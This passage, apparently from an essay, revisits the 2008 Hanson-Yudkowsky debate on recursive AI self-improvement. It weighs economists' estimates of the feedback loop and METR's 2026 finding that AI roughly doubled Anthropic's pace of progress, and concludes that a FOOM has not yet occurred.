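Of the 2008 claims, the one about Cyc has the least controversial verdict. Hanson expected AIs to be able to use Cyc long before they could use ordinary human writing, but the opposite happened.

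### Objections about sharing and computing power

Several commenters disputed the verdict on content. One argued that two language models can't pass knowledge to each other directly, so developers mostly train each new model from scratch. Others replied that you can sometimes combine two networks by averaging their weights, but generally only if both started from the same partly trained network. Yudkowsky had allowed for something like this in 2008, writing that AIs with the same programmers and architecture might manage to share what they had learned, with a fair amount of work.

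A less direct method is to train one model on text that another has written. This partly fits Yudkowsky's expectation that developers would share raw data and let each AI do its own learning. But the text also carries over some of the first model's skills, which is closer to what Hanson expected. A developer can use this method without the consent of the first model's owner. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused three competitors of illicitly training on its models' output.

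Commenters also disagreed about what counts as an improvement to an AI. The reviewer meant improvements to the design, which researchers publish and reuse. One commenter thought Yudkowsky meant improvements in how a particular system thinks, which a language model stores in its weights. On that reading Yudkowsky was right, because a change to one model's weights is nearly useless to another model. But his conclusion that gains would stay local does not follow, because competitors can copy the design and train their own models.

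The reviewer considered Yudkowsky's view of computing power one of his clearest mistakes. In 2008 he had guessed that a desktop computer of that year, or perhaps one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's. A commenter gave figures for 2012 to 2020. Better algorithms reduced the computing needed for one standard image task by a factor of 44, while the computing used in the largest training runs rose more than 10,000-fold. If the two effects simply multiply, algorithms account for at most

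ln 44 / (ln 44 + ln 10,000) ≈ 29%

of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. Another commenter objected that the factor of 44 measures progress on one specific task and says little about algorithms in general.

Some commenters defended Yudkowsky with a thought experiment. They argued that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from a few papers on modern methods than from a shipment of modern processors, because they would not have known what to run on them. But the two may not be separable. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, a group of economists, describe an extreme case in an appendix to a 2026 paper. If A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training, an AI's capability is

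C = min(A, T) × T

With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further adds nothing without more computers. If the real world is even partly like this, there is no fixed answer to whether algorithms or computers caused the gains.

Yudkowsky has also claimed credit for expecting one fairly simple system to handle many subjects, as GPT-3 did. The reviewer searched the debate and found no clear prediction of this. A commenter nevertheless thought Yudkowsky had clearly done better than Hanson on general architectures and on how soon powerful AI would arrive, and that Hanson had done better on massive investment and on large projects that sell their products to the world.

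### Estimates of the feedback in 2026

In 2008 nobody could measure k, the strength of the feedback, for a serious AI project. By 2026 AI systems were helping to develop their successors, and researchers had begun to estimate k.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether progress in AI would keep speeding up if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same. In their model it does if

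(return to research) × (effect of AI on research) × (effect of algorithms on AI) > 1

They estimated the return to research by comparing two growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency and the effort spent improving it had both roughly tripled each year, so this term is about 1. They measured AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The score rises by about 6.5 points whenever algorithms become e times (about 2.7 times) as efficient. The middle term therefore has to be more than 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point must make research at least roughly 15% more productive.

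Cunningham and colleagues looked at two Claude models, released more than a year apart and with scores 16 points apart, to see how close the loop was to the threshold. Anthropic's engineers had reported that AI made them about four times as productive. If all of that gain came over those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%, since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09. This is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues thought the engineers had probably overestimated their gains.

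The next table varies the gain over those 16 points and keeps their other figures fixed. The loop's strength is then 6.5 × ln(gain) / 16, with a threshold of 1.

| Gain in research productivity | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.11 |
| 1.6 times | 0.19 |
| 2 times | 0.28 |
| 4 times | 0.56 |
| 11.7 times | 1.00 |

Naam, a futurist and novelist, estimated that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His estimate implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which corresponds to the gains in the first two rows. Much of the gap between his estimate and the economists' could therefore depend on how much AI helps researchers.

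A strength below 1 means percentage growth slows, not that growth stops as Eurisko's did. It also doesn't describe what happens while companies are still adding people and computers.

The average over 16 points may also hide a recent change. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of AI on research to grow, because early language models were of little use to researchers and later ones helped a great deal. In a July note published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of the economists called the paper's calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

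### Why a strong loop might weaken

Cunningham and colleagues also showed how a loop could pass the threshold for a while and then weaken. If training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double, because the other process still uses as much computing as before. Eurisko had a similar limitation, since it improved its heuristics but not the main loop that ran them.

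Easy improvements may also run out, as Hanson argued in 1998. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Many observers had noticed that AI working alone was finding only the easiest improvements.

METR tested this on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR gave six AI models a version that people had already improved many times, and let them spend up to $10,000 on computing power and other costs. The models made only small contributions. However, METR estimated that human work had cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain, so $10,000 of it would also have bought only about 4%. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the remaining gains were expensive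 than that AI was worse than people at finding them.

Figures from OpenAI show more clearly how much the models depend on people. Naam reports that on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help 86% of the time. If a project needed ten such tasks in a row and the failures were independent, the models would finish it unaided only about 22% of the time (0.86¹⁰). Anthropic reported that its models collaborated on or led more than 90% of its research tasks, but carried out none fully autonomously.

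In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, a follow-up from October, Naam adds that running more copies of a model helps solve many problems faster but helps much less with harder problems. If he is right, a company can't easily make up for weak feedback by running a million copies.

Data may be another bottleneck, an argument that resembles Hanson's about content. Transformer describes how an AI can write mathematics problems, keep those with answers it can check, and train on them. This works much less well when checking an answer requires people or the physical world. Optimists expect AI to find a way to learn new subjects from very little real-world data. In the terms of the 2008 debate, they expect a better architecture to reduce the need for content.

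### A twofold speed-up

In November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, according to METR, the company had made about two years of progress in one. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

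METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the speed of progress doubled, this means it would have risen by only 20% without AI. METR considered both the doubling and AI's share of it very uncertain, and thought progress could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress elsewhere, and growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

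The evidence also depends on models that outsiders can't test. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* treats the report as a sign that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, but concedes that the released models alone fit a steady trend with a single jump. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

Employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had reported for a previous model a few months earlier. By the economists' figures, if productivity really doubled and the new model scored less than about 4.5 points higher than the old one, the loop would be above the threshold. But METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them quickly and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

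Even with a twofold speed-up, the loop might not sustain itself. The economists' test concerns what would happen if people and computing power stayed fixed, but companies kept adding both. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, mentions sceptics who attribute Anthropic's progress to spending on computers that is growing even faster. METR's finding about training does not fully refute this view, because progress may still depend on computing power that grows at a steady rate, and companies also use a lot of computing power for experiments.

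The removal of evidence is relevant to the dispute about locality. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that publishing the details could give others "a roadmap". He evidently believes that competitors could use Anthropic's improvements, as Hanson had expected. But the company can still maintain a lead for as long as it keeps the improvements secret. Yudkowsky had expected gains to stay local because AI designs would be too different, and secrecy could keep them local even when the designs are similar.

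### What has not happened yet

Few of these arguments depend on Eurisko. Cunningham and colleagues credit Yudkowsky with popularizing the term "recursive self-improvement", but their main text mentions neither Eurisko nor Cyc. The 2023 post uses Cyc to test the two men's predictions, and mentions Eurisko mainly to explain why Lenat thought AI needed so much knowledge. Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s, is less useful as evidence now that there is a far larger example of AI helping to improve AI.

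The new example does not yet test Yudkowsky's central claim. He expected the real FOOM to begin when an AI could do AI theory as well as the people who build it, but METR found that research still advanced mainly through people working with AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that one of the company's models made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of the comparisons, though choosing a good next step is only part of running a research programme.

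The speed-up so far is also tiny compared with a FOOM. To make ten years of progress in a week, a company would have to move about 520 times as fast as before. METR estimates a speed-up of 2 times, so reaching 520 would take about eight more doublings. Whether those happen depends on how the loop changes once AI needs no human help, and the economists have almost no data about that.

According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from unreliable arithmetic in 2023 to solving a famous open problem in 2026. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas point out that each unit of progress in AI has cost more than the last, and conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find. The success in mathematics supports Patel's view only to the extent that machines can also check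 answers in AI research quickly. Many ideas for building better AI can't be tested without training a new model, which isn't necessary for checking a proof.

Yudkowsky's prediction that self-improvement would skip the middle range of speeds also remains open. Progress at twice the old rate is well within the human timescale, but people still do much of the work, so this fits the researcher-driven path he allowed for. It would count much more heavily against him if AI took over the research and progress stayed at two or three times the old rate for years. Hanson's forecast would look wrong if one company's AI took over the research and left every competitor far behind within weeks.
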